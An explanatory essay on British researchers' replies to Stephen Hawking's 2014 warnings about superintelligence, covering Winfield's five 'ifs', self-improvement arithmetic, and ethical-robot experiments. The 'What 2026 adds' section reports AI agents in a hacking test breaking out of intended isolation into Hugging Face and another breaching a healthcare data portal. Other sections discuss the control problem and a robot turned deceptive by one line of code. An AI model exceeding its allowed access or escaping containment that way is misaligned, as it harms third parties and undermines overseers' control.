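# How British AI and robotics researchers answered Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligent machines

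## What did Hawking warn of, and whom did the press ask for a reply?

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned, first in a newspaper article and then in a BBC interview, that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring the human race to an end. British robotics and AI researchers responded in the papers, on the radio and on their universities' websites, but they disagreed. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, thought the danger was improbable. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, campaigned against weapons that pick their own targets and wanted people to look at the robots already in use. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, thought the long-term question was worth working on, though without panic. Some of these researchers also drafted ethical principles and technical standards for robots and advised Parliament, so their disagreement is relevant to British policy as well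 as to predictions about machines.

### The article of May 2014

Hawking wrote his first statement with three co-authors, on the occasion of the film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp. The Independent ran it on 1 May 2014, while the film was in cinemas, as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014). A nearly identical text, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), was already in circulation by 22 April. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was the only one of the four whose field was AI. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

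The Independent put Hawking's name in its headline, which made him look like the leader of the group. Haggstrom (2014), a Swedish mathematician who blogged about the article that month, guessed that Tegmark did the writing, because it resembled an earlier piece of Tegmark's in content and style. His guess is a reason not to treat every line as Hawking's own.

Hawking and his co-authors first reasoned that human intelligence has produced everything civilisation offers, so tools that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. They then discussed the dangers in order of how soon they might arrive, starting with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. They next considered the economy, where AI might create both great wealth and great dislocation, and then turned to machines more intelligent than people.

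Hawking and his colleagues supported these claims with a physical argument and a mechanism. They argued that no law of physics stops particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then improve its own design again and again. It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not even understand. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. The physical argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show whether engineers can build such a machine, or when.

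The best-remembered passage compares AI to an alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, yet Hawking and his co-authors thought the world was treating AI in roughly this way. They asked only for more research, complaining that little serious work went on outside four non-profit institutes. They had a stake in the complaint, since Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014), and Tegmark had just helped to found another. In a 2016 speech, which the university published as *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking recalled that they had called for research in 2014.

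Campaigners who wanted attention on present-day weapons also quoted Hawking. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons, has an entry on the article that singles out the calls for a ban on such weapons.

### The interview of December 2014

Hawking's second statement contained much less than the first but reached far more people. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, and spoke through a computer. Intel had built him a new system, and the British company SwiftKey had supplied software that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. On 2 December 2014 the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, interviewed him about it. Because the word prediction was a basic form of AI, Cellan-Jones asked about AI in general. They also discussed terrorists' use of the internet, privacy, and the synthetic voice that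 Hawking refused to change because it had become his trademark. The BBC described the interview as "wide ranging" in *Stephen Hawking: Full interview with Rory Cellan-Jones*.

Hawking said that the primitive forms of AI had proved very useful. He then said, in the sentence that made the news, that he thought the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a report for the news agency AFP, included his "I think" in its fuller quotation. The BBC's lead story, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, dropped those words and opened with the flatter claim that efforts to create thinking machines "pose a threat to our very existence". A day later, The Register's *Hawking* (2014) kept his hedge in the text, under the headline "RISE of the MACHINES could DESTROY HUMANITY".

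His reasons took up two sentences. Spelled out, they run like this:

1. People build a machine that can match them.
2. The machine "would take off on its own" and redesign itself, faster each time.
3. Human beings change only at the pace of biological evolution, which is slow.
4. People therefore cannot compete, and the machines supersede them.

Hawking's argument rests mainly on the comparison of speeds, and it leaves out three things. First, it gives no date. Bishop records in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that Cellan-Jones had asked how far engineers had come along the path to AI, but the widely quoted answer describes what happens when they arrive. Second, Hawking gave no reason why each improvement would make the next one quicker, as his argument requires, and Winfield expected each to be harder than the last. Third, a superseded species is not necessarily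 extinct. Getting from "superseded" to "the end of the human race" requires some reason why the machines would act against people or take what people need to live, and Hawking did not give one on the BBC. He could hardly have covered all this in two quotable sentences while talking about his speech software, but the press asked other people to respond to those sentences.

### The vocabulary, and where it came from

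Every AI system in use in 2014 was what researchers call *narrow AI*, meaning that it was good at one kind of task but could not transfer that skill to others. Winfield (2014), on the blog page headed *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave chess programs, search engines, automated trading and the software in driverless cars as examples. Atkinson (2017), in *'The Robots are Coming!'*, repeated a journalist's example that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but would have struggled against a three-year-old at noughts and crosses.

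Hawking's "full" AI is what others call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Winfield compared it to a toddler, who discovers that a wooden block is something to stack, bang, or stand on to reach a shelf. He also thought that such a machine would very likely have to be self-aware. Ingham and Mollard had a looser idea, a machine that can pass for a human being or think creatively. A researcher who says that "true AI" is far off may therefore be talking about consciousness, conversation or competence at work.

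*Superintelligence* is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that a machine able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass human ability. This is Hawking's second step. The *technological singularity* is the point at which such self-improvement would make the human future unpredictable. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the next. For example, a machine might reach human level and then improve slowly, or an intelligence explosion might happen without killing anyone.

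Long before Hawking, Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, the species should "feel greatly humbled". Wilks (2019) quotes this passage, but Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* leaves it out. Irving Good, who had worked with Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park, described in 1965 an "ultraintelligent machine" that would use its intellect to improve itself. Good found it curious that people so seldom raised the matter outside science fiction. The much later essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes his lines alongside Hawking's. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked of a singularity in the 1950s, the writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to Good's idea, and the futurologist Ray Kurzweil made it popular.

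The roboticist Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading, had already given a similar warning in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that robots already had the brain power of an insect, would soon have that of a cat and then a human, and would eventually subjugate people. Mark Bishop, who worked under Warwick at Reading, recalls in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that he did not agree with Warwick then either.

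By 2014 there was a better case for such warnings. Between Hawking's two statements, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Brundage (2015) reviewed for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary, including the *control problem*, his name for how to keep a very capable AI acting as its makers intend. In an interview for the Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he granted that existing systems beat people only at narrowly defined tasks. Hawking, Bill Gates and the entrepreneur Elon Musk all praised the book. Wilks, an AI researcher, suspected that science fiction lay behind the revival of such warnings.

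### How a warning became a dispute

In its first report, the BBC followed Hawking's words with the line that others are "less gloomy", and then quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he conceded the possibility that worried Hawking, telling the BBC that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, sideline them or destroy them.

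In a second piece that week, *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, Cellan-Jones asked two more people to respond. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". Alex Leveringhaus, a moral philosopher at Oxford who had just co-written a report on robotic weapons, was more concerned about removing humans from the act of killing. Both welcomed Hawking's intervention.

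University press offices also published responses. Imperial College London's notice, *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*, consists largely of sentences from the BBC, a link to a video in which Shanahan introduces AI, and the remark that he is one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. It contains no argument against Hawking. In Liverpool's *Viewpoint: "Hawking AI comments, no cause for panic"*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis said that nobody was close to building general AI and that the ethics of existing autonomous systems posed more pressing problems. Her group was using mathematical proof to check, for instance, that a search-and-rescue robot would not leave a building before searching every room.

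Ingham and Mollard of AFP wrote on 6 December that the experts they had interviewed "were divided", with some holding that even a distant threat should be taken seriously and others finding the warning overblown. Bostrom and Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne, were in the first group, and Cerqui was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had spoken out. Two French AI specialists, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Mathieu Lafourcade, were in the second, and Ganascia said that Hawking had no data to support him. Allan Tucker of Brunel University and Tony Cohn of Leeds described how much machines still lacked. Bostrom also said that the threat was not immediate, so the two groups disagreed less about the state of the technology than about whether a remote danger called for concern now.

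The main British replies, in order:

- **10 August 2014, The Observer.** Alan Winfield, Bristol. The Guardian's website, which carries both papers, first listed the article on 9 August.
- **2 December 2014, the BBC.** Rollo Carpenter, in the lead story. The same evening a broadcast item, *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014), had Murray Shanahan on how seriously to take Hawking.
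- **The same week, the BBC.** Ben Medlock and Alex Leveringhaus.
- **After the interview, BBC Radio Merseyside.** Louise Dennis, Liverpool.
- **6 December 2014, AFP.** Nick Bostrom, Allan Tucker and Tony Cohn.
- **The following week, The Independent.** Mark Bishop, by now professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, in *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*. He published a longer essay in the online magazine Scientia Salon in March 2015.
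- **By 13 January 2015, The Conversation.** Tony Prescott, Sheffield: Prescott (2015), in *No Need to Panic*, thought dangerous AI a long way off.
- **9 February 2015, The Observer.** Joanna Bryson, Bath, who told The Observer (2015) that it was wrong to think of AI as alien.
- **12 June 2015, The Guardian.** Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, in *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy* (2015), which takes up Musk's fears.

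The first entry, Winfield's, is the best-known British reply to Hawking, but it appeared nearly four months before the BBC interview, and he does not mention Hawking in the text he submitted. He was writing about believers in the singularity in general, both hopeful and fearful. The only person whose views he discusses at any length is Bostrom, and he agreed with Bostrom that too few people were working on control.

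Editors also made Winfield's position sound stronger. He titled his own copy "We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis", and in it he calls the risk improbable, "while not impossible", and admits to being a little worried. The Observer published it as *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (Winfield, 2014). Two days later the website Robohub described the doomsayers' belief, added "They're wrong", and pointed its readers to the Observer article.

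The available figures don't show whether Hawking caused the wave of coverage that followed his interview. Atkinson counted 34 significant articles on AI in The Guardian and The Observer over 18 months, most of which expressed concern about its effect on society. The articles he cites date from 2015 to 2017, and he has no matching count for the period before the interview. The Guardian's topic page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014) already held 162 items that September, but it collected everything on the subject, including an item about a singing robot. Alarm about robots was also much older than the interview. Atkinson found a 1953 article with the words "The Robots are Coming!" and a 1949 book whose author wondered how people would control "these robots, these Frankensteins".

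## Why did Alan Winfield think the risk improbable?

Alan Winfield argued in his Observer article of August 2014 that too many hard things would have to happen before superintelligence. He had seen similarly slow progress in his own field, evolutionary robotics. Researchers there breed robot designs much as farmers breed cattle, keeping the best of each generation and varying them. After about twenty years of this work, Winfield (2014), in *Robot Bodies and how to Evolve them*, could count only a handful of physical robots whose bodies had evolved this way, and they were very simple robots with very simple behaviour.

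### The five "ifs"

Winfield called the route to disaster "a sequence of big ifs". In his order:

1. People build an AI equivalent to a human being.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It then succeeds in improving itself until it is superintelligent.
4. The superintelligence, by accident or out of malice, starts to consume resources.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

If all five happen, he wrote, "we may well have a problem". He put no figures on them, so any arithmetic has to use invented ones. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps:

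P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the chance of the first step, and each later p is the chance of its step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Chance of each step (illustrative) | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

The number of steps doesn't by itself show that the risk is small. Giving each step an even chance puts the risk at 3 per cent, but someone who thinks each step very likely would expect the disaster. Winfield therefore needed reasons to think at least some of the steps unlikely.

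The words "given that" matter most at the fifth step, which is about whether people could switch off a machine that is already far cleverer than they are and has begun to take resources. Someone who put the chance of failure at 10 per cent for an ordinary computer might well put it at 80 per cent for that machine. Multiplying by the first figure instead of the second would make the total one-eighth of what it should be.

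The product also covers only one way a disaster could happen. A machine might improve itself without fully understanding itself, or do enormous damage while still well short of superintelligence. Each of these possibilities adds to the total risk, so even if the probabilities were exactly right, multiplying the five "ifs" would give only a minimum for that total.

Winfield wrote in a footnote that each "if" needed detailed consideration and that he had really only touched on the first. Two footnotes deal briefly with the second and third. He stated the fourth and fifth without arguing for them. The fourth needs a good deal of explaining, since every computer consumes resources. He presumably meant that the machine would take what people need to live, but he did not say why it would, and neither did Hawking on the BBC.

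### The first step: building the machine

Most of the article is about the first "if". Winfield thought a human-equivalent machine would probably have to learn over some years, as a child does, and would have to understand meaning and context. He thought the gap between narrow AI and such a machine might be wider than the gap between present space flight and faster-than-light travel. Physicists have candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive that are consistent with general relativity, such as the Alcubierre drive, but nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

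The comparison has a serious weakness, because humans already have general intelligence, while nobody has ever observed anything travel faster than light. The physical argument that Hawking and his co-authors made in May starts from the human example. The missing theory also matters less if people can produce something without understanding it, as breeders did for centuries before anyone knew about genes.

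Winfield used the same example, faster-than-light travel, to accuse people worried about superintelligence of "privileging the hypothesis", the fallacy of taking one possibility seriously before any evidence has singled it out from countless others. He asked readers to imagine being told that people might invent faster-than-light travel in the next hundred years, and then hearing all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. They would want all such research stopped at once, although nobody had given them a reason to expect the invention. He thought that talk of superintelligence worked the same way and distracted people from other dangers. His complaint is fair against anyone who argues only from the horror of the outcome, but it has less force against someone who proposes a mechanism, as Good and Hawking did with self-improvement, because other people can then examine the mechanism.

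He did examine one way round the missing theory. In a blog post of July 2014 he named three approaches to human-equivalent AI: design it, reverse-engineer it, or evolve it. Evolution is attractive because nobody has to understand the result. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that once people had evolved an AI, they would probably soon be able to improve the evolutionary algorithm and get a better one. Winfield's hunch was that the electricity bill would be colossal, and he tried to work it out:

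- Simulating and testing one creature with the neural complexity of a human being might take about 10¹⁴ kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules.
- Evolution needs many individuals over many generations, with other species evolving alongside, and most runs would fail and have to start again. For all of this he allowed a factor of one million, which he called very optimistic.
- The total comes to 100,000 exajoules.
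- People used about 539 exajoules of energy in 2010, so the project would take the whole world's supply for nearly 200 years.

The factor of one million is a guess, as Winfield more or less admits, and the first figure depends on how much energy a computer needs for each calculation. If computers became a thousand times more efficient, the estimate would fall from 185 years of the world's energy to about ten weeks. That would still be an absurd amount to use on one experiment, so the estimate is a good reason to doubt that anyone will get human-equivalent AI by rerunning evolution. It doesn't apply to the other two approaches.

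### The second and third steps: understanding and improving itself

In his first footnote, Winfield argued that the second "if" is harder to satisfy than it looks. An AI as clever as most people would not be clever enough, because most people could not design such an AI. It would need to know everything its designer knew, or more likely everything the entire design team knew, and also have some insights the team had missed. He thought this "surely very unlikely".

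Winfield was right that matching an average person is not enough. But engineers could set a thousand copies of a program to work on different parts of the job, so no single machine would need to know everything the team knew. His second "if", that the machine fully understands itself, may also be unnecessary. If people can build a machine without fully understanding it, a machine can perhaps improve itself without fully understanding itself.

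In a footnote on the third "if", Winfield questioned an assumption central to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He saw no sound basis for assuming that even an AI as clever as a very good cognitive scientist could easily improve itself. He thought it more logical to suppose that each gain in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the last, which would slow further progress.

Whether the machine's self-improvement slows down depends on whether the difficulty of each redesign grows faster than the machine's ability as a designer. Suppose, for illustration, that each redesign doubles that ability and that the first takes a year.

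- **Each redesign is one and a half times as hard as the one before.** The second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the machine gets through any number of them within four years.
- **Each is twice as hard.** Every redesign takes a year, for ever.
- **Each is three times as hard.** Every redesign takes half as long again as the one before, and progress slows to a crawl.

In all three cases each gain is harder than the last, as Winfield supposed, but the first still leads to an intelligence explosion. To rule one out, he needed the stronger claim that difficulty grows at least as fast as ability. He gave no argument for that claim, and Hawking had not argued for the opposite either.

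### What 2026 adds

In 2014 neither of them could have observed a machine doing AI research, but by 2026 some machines were doing it. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The rise is still steep, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

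It is too early to count that as evidence that Winfield's brake is slowing progress, even though machines are doing far more of the work. If machines did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would still take 74 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about a third. Machines would have to take over at least half of the work before the pace could double, however easy or hard each gain in intelligence turned out to be. If their share reached 90 per cent and the pace still hardly moved, that would be strong evidence for Winfield. The figures do count against the view that machines would contribute little to AI research, but Winfield's footnote did not claim that.

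The evidence on the fifth "if" is less favourable to Winfield. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but during the test they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it identified them as the likely attackers about a week later, several days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. It then moved to contain them.

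People did pull the plug, but Winfield's phrase makes that sound like a single action. Somebody first has to notice that a machine is misbehaving, then find out whose machine it is, and then reach it. OpenAI was slow at the first two steps with agents that were much less than superintelligent. Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, mentions another OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's universal healthcare system in June of that year.

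Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Shao in that interview that highly capable systems could hack or obtain credentials in ways their developers had not anticipated. He does not concentrate on existential risk from a hypothetical superintelligence, but he wants researchers to keep studying AI systems that develop more capable versions of themselves. His position is close to the one Winfield held twelve years earlier, in 2014.

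### Does "improbable" mean that people can ignore it?

The philosopher Huw Price argues that a low probability isn't enough to dismiss a risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the rule of safety that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* against talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. He does not mention Winfield, but his argument applies to Winfield's article too, even if Winfield was right about the odds. Price had been academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was defending his own former line of work.

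Price takes part of his argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that people set the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people who aren't having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite mistake, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If AI could kill everybody, wrongly dismissing the danger would be by far the worse mistake, so Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss it.

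Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets had warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and they spent hours the evening before the launch arguing for a delay. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management had said it was aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but NASA engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. Price wants a stricter standard than either for a danger to the whole species. He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

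For all five steps in Winfield's chain to have a joint chance of 1 in 100,000, each would need a chance of 10 per cent on average. For 1 in 10 million, each would need about 4 per cent. If we give the last two steps even chances, since Winfield gave no reason to think them unlikely, the first three would have to average less than 1 per cent each to reach 1 in 10 million. Winfield's "improbable" would have to mean extremely improbable for the risk to fall below Price's threshold, and a comparison with spaceships can't support that much confidence.

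Winfield's example of faster-than-light travel shows a problem with Price's rule. If the imagined harm is large enough, people following the rule would have to take almost any story seriously. Price guards against this by telling people to listen to experts, and he notes that leading scientists such as Stuart Russell are worried about AI. But he also accepts that there are major figures on both sides. His rule is therefore a good reason to have capable people study the danger, but a much weaker guide to how much money and attention it should get.

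In 2014 Winfield would have agreed with much of this, since he wanted people to be "cautious and prepared". By 2017 he sounded more dismissive, and Price's objection does apply to what he said then. In his opening statement at a British Academy debate, which Robohub published in *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", interesting perhaps for a conversation in the pub.

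Some of the change may come from years of dealing with newspapers. Winfield told the same audience that a science journalist had phoned him in 2009 about a meeting of AI researchers on robot ethics. They agreed that it was a rather dull story of scientists behaving responsibly. It appeared that Sunday as "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and he spent the next couple of days on the radio explaining that scientists had no such fear. In 2017 he said that robotics needed old-fashioned safety engineering. Like Price, he pointed to aviation, but he focused on regulation and the investigation of every accident, which he said were the reasons people trust aircraft.

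### Ethical robots as work on the control problem

In the summer of 2014 Winfield heard Nick Bostrom say on a Guardian podcast that many people were trying to make a superintelligence and hardly anyone was working on the control problem. Winfield agreed "100%" and counted himself among the few working on it. Although he thought the danger improbable, he believed the work would be useful whether or not a superintelligence ever arrived, because the not-very-intelligent robots of the near future would need to be ethical as well as safe. He had helped draw up a set of principles for robotics in 2010. He also suggested that robotics and AI research might have to pass an ethics committee, as research on human subjects does.

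Winfield's own contribution was a robot he built in Bristol with Wenguo Liu and Christian Blum, a visiting doctoral student from Berlin who programmed it. An ordinary controller steers the robot towards a goal. What they called a consequence engine runs alongside the controller and simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone else who is there. Twice a second, the engine simulates the next ten seconds for each of about thirty possible actions and marks down the ones that end badly. Winfield described it as a governor because it determines only what the robot should not do and leaves the rest to the controller.

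Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot and a person near a hole in the ground. The person is walking towards the hole. The robot has four possible actions, and the engine scores how dangerous each would be, from 0 for safe to 10 for a fall into the hole, with 4 for a gentle collision.

| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
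| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, which a robot programmed only to avoid collisions would never do.

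The ethical robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and a second e-puck stood in for the human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square, marked only in software, in an arena of about two metres by two. Only the ethical robot had the hole's position. On its own, it avoided the hole and reached its goal every time. With one proxy human heading for the hole, the ethical robot cut across the proxy's path every time, and the proxy's collision-avoidance turned it away.

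Then the team added a second proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first, and ran the trial 33 times. The robot rescued one of the two in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 it rescued neither, although it had time to save one. The videos showed that it failed because it set off towards one, turned almost at once towards the other, and lost the seconds it needed. Winfield called this dithering. The team had given the robot no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, partly because Winfield thought ethicists should decide on such a rule, and partly to see what the robot would do without one.

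Even the successes depended a good deal on luck. Winfield and his colleagues explain that the robots never started from exactly the same spot and at the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger slightly before the other and the robot committed to that rescue. In the three double rescues, it dealt with the first robot quickly enough to reach the second.

The ethical robot was a first attempt. Winfield and his colleagues called it a proof of principle and said they were not claiming that it was ethical in a sense that an ethicist might accept. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* explains that the robot judges actions only by their consequences, because a simulation can estimate those, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. In a later paper that mentions the warnings of Gates, Musk and Hawking as background, Vanderelst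 and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other group that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

The Bristol experiment, though, leaves out the hard part of Bostrom's control problem, a machine more capable than the people in charge of it. The programmers supplied the map, the hole, the possible actions and the rule, and an overhead camera system gave the robot the location of everything. The governor can veto only the harm that it predicts. To govern a superintelligence in this way, people would need a simulation good enough to predict the effects of its actions, and Hawking feared that nobody could keep up with such a machine.

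### How an ethical robot goes wrong

Winfield spent the next few years looking for faults in his own idea. One question was whether anybody could be sure that the engine picks the right action. Louise Dennis of Liverpool, who had told people not to panic about Hawking's remarks, worked on this with her colleague Michael Fisher. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine for a model checker, a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of another program. To keep the number of runs finite, they shrank the arena to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle.

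Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because humans sometimes did fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot, leaving no safe straight path. They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes there is a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. This is a useful guarantee about the robot's decisions, but it depends on those beliefs being true, and nobody can check every case outside a grid of 25 squares.

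The second question was what happens if somebody wants the robot to behave badly. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) set up a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. They used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, one as the human player and the other as her assistant. The player chose between two large buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. Only the assistant knew which was right, so the player in effect chose at random. About once a second, the assistant predicted which button she was heading for and compared five actions: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button.

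To compare them it gave each player's predicted final position a score

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

where d is that player's distance from the wrong button, and β and t are constants, set at 10 and 0.25. The score is close to 1 for someone well away from the wrong button and close to 0 for someone standing on it. The assistant then carried out the action with the highest total score, provided that the choice made enough difference. Everything depended on what went into the total:

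- **Ethical robot:** total = the human's score. When she headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one.
- **Competitive robot:** total = the robot's own score. It went to the right button itself and disregarded what she did.
- **Aggressive robot:** total = minus the human's score. When she headed for the right button, it pointed her to the wrong one, and when she was already going wrong it did nothing.

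The three differ by one line of code. To help people, a robot needs a good model of what they want and how they will react, and it can use the same model to cheat them. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed, but they doubted that this would stop a determined designer or a hacker. They concluded that engineers cannot prevent such misuse without regulation and law.

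The result also shows a limit of the control problem as Bostrom framed it, because the aggressive robot does exactly what its maker intends. Somebody can build one without any of the five "ifs" coming true, which fits Winfield's view that people should worry first about the AI they already have.

### What he has said since 2023

Winfield and Elon Musk both signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. This was a larger demand than any in Winfield's Observer article, where he had suggested ethical approval for AI research and laughed at the idea of stopping a whole line of research because of what it might lead to.

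Winfield explained his views in *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, an interview on the website of his university, UWE Bristol. The interviewer asked whether Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had been right to speak out about the dangers of AI. Winfield said that Hinton was right to call out the dangers of "GPT4 and related AI technology", and that he himself felt somewhat vindicated after worrying about robot and AI ethics for nearly 15 years.

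The danger he named there was a system already in use, so signing the letter is consistent with everything he wrote about the five "ifs". He does not appear to have published a new estimate of the extinction risk or withdrawn the word "fantasy".

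## Why did Bishop, Prescott, Shadbolt and Bryson doubt that machines would supersede people?

Hawking compared people, who evolve slowly, with machines that redesign themselves, and concluded that people could not compete. Winfield replied that nobody was likely to build such a machine. Mark Bishop and Tony Prescott objected to the comparison because people would have machines too. Bishop, at Goldsmiths in London, thought that a person working with a computer would always beat the computer alone. Prescott, who directed the Sheffield Centre for Robotics, similarly thought that humanity as a whole, working with its machines, would outdo machines alone. Nigel Shadbolt and Joanna Bryson worried more about what people did with their machines than about whether the machines would be cleverer than people.

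### Bishop's "humanity gap"

Bishop told The Independent in December 2014 that there would always be a "humanity gap" between any AI and a real human mind. His argument has four steps:

1. A computer running a program has no consciousness, no understanding and no mathematical insight, however good the program is.
2. Some parts of the human mind will therefore always be beyond computers.
3. Because of this gap, a person working with any given AI is always more powerful than that AI working alone.
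4. A runaway explosion would need an AI that outdoes people in every domain, so it cannot happen.

Bishop is more careful in his chapter *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* than he was in the newspaper, writing that the gap exists *if* his arguments are correct. Another reason for his doubt is that AI researchers have often announced breakthroughs that came to little. He borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey that gets slightly nearer the moon by climbing a tree but will never reach it that way.

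Some British researchers were already trying to build conscious machines. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had given about £500,000 to a team at Essex and Bristol that hoped to make a humanoid robot called Cronos conscious, and Kevin Warwick's group at Reading claimed to have robots "as conscious as a slug". Bishop responds with his own argument, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies".

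Suppose a robot sees red because its computer runs a program that takes it through states A, B, C and D. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of physical states. Anyone can pair the rock's first state with A, its second with B, and so on, and on that pairing the rock has run the same program. If running the program is enough for seeing red, the rock sees red too. So does Bishop's cup of tea, and with other pairings both have every other experience. Most people would refuse to believe this, and Bishop says they must also refuse to believe that a program could make a robot conscious.

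Critics such as David Chalmers reply that the computer would have gone through different states if the robot had been looking at something blue, whereas the rock's states would have been the same. Bishop deliberately considers only one run on one input, so those other possibilities never arise. They disagree about whether what a machine would have done on a different input can affect what it feels.

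Bishop's argument that computers can't understand comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule, which is all a computer does, isn't enough for understanding.

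Bishop thought that Searle's point applied equally to a Google network that learned in 2012 to recognise cats from ten million images from YouTube videos. He also cited a later experiment in which researchers made a network misclassify pictures with changes too small for people to see. A network that understood what was in the pictures would presumably not make such a mistake.

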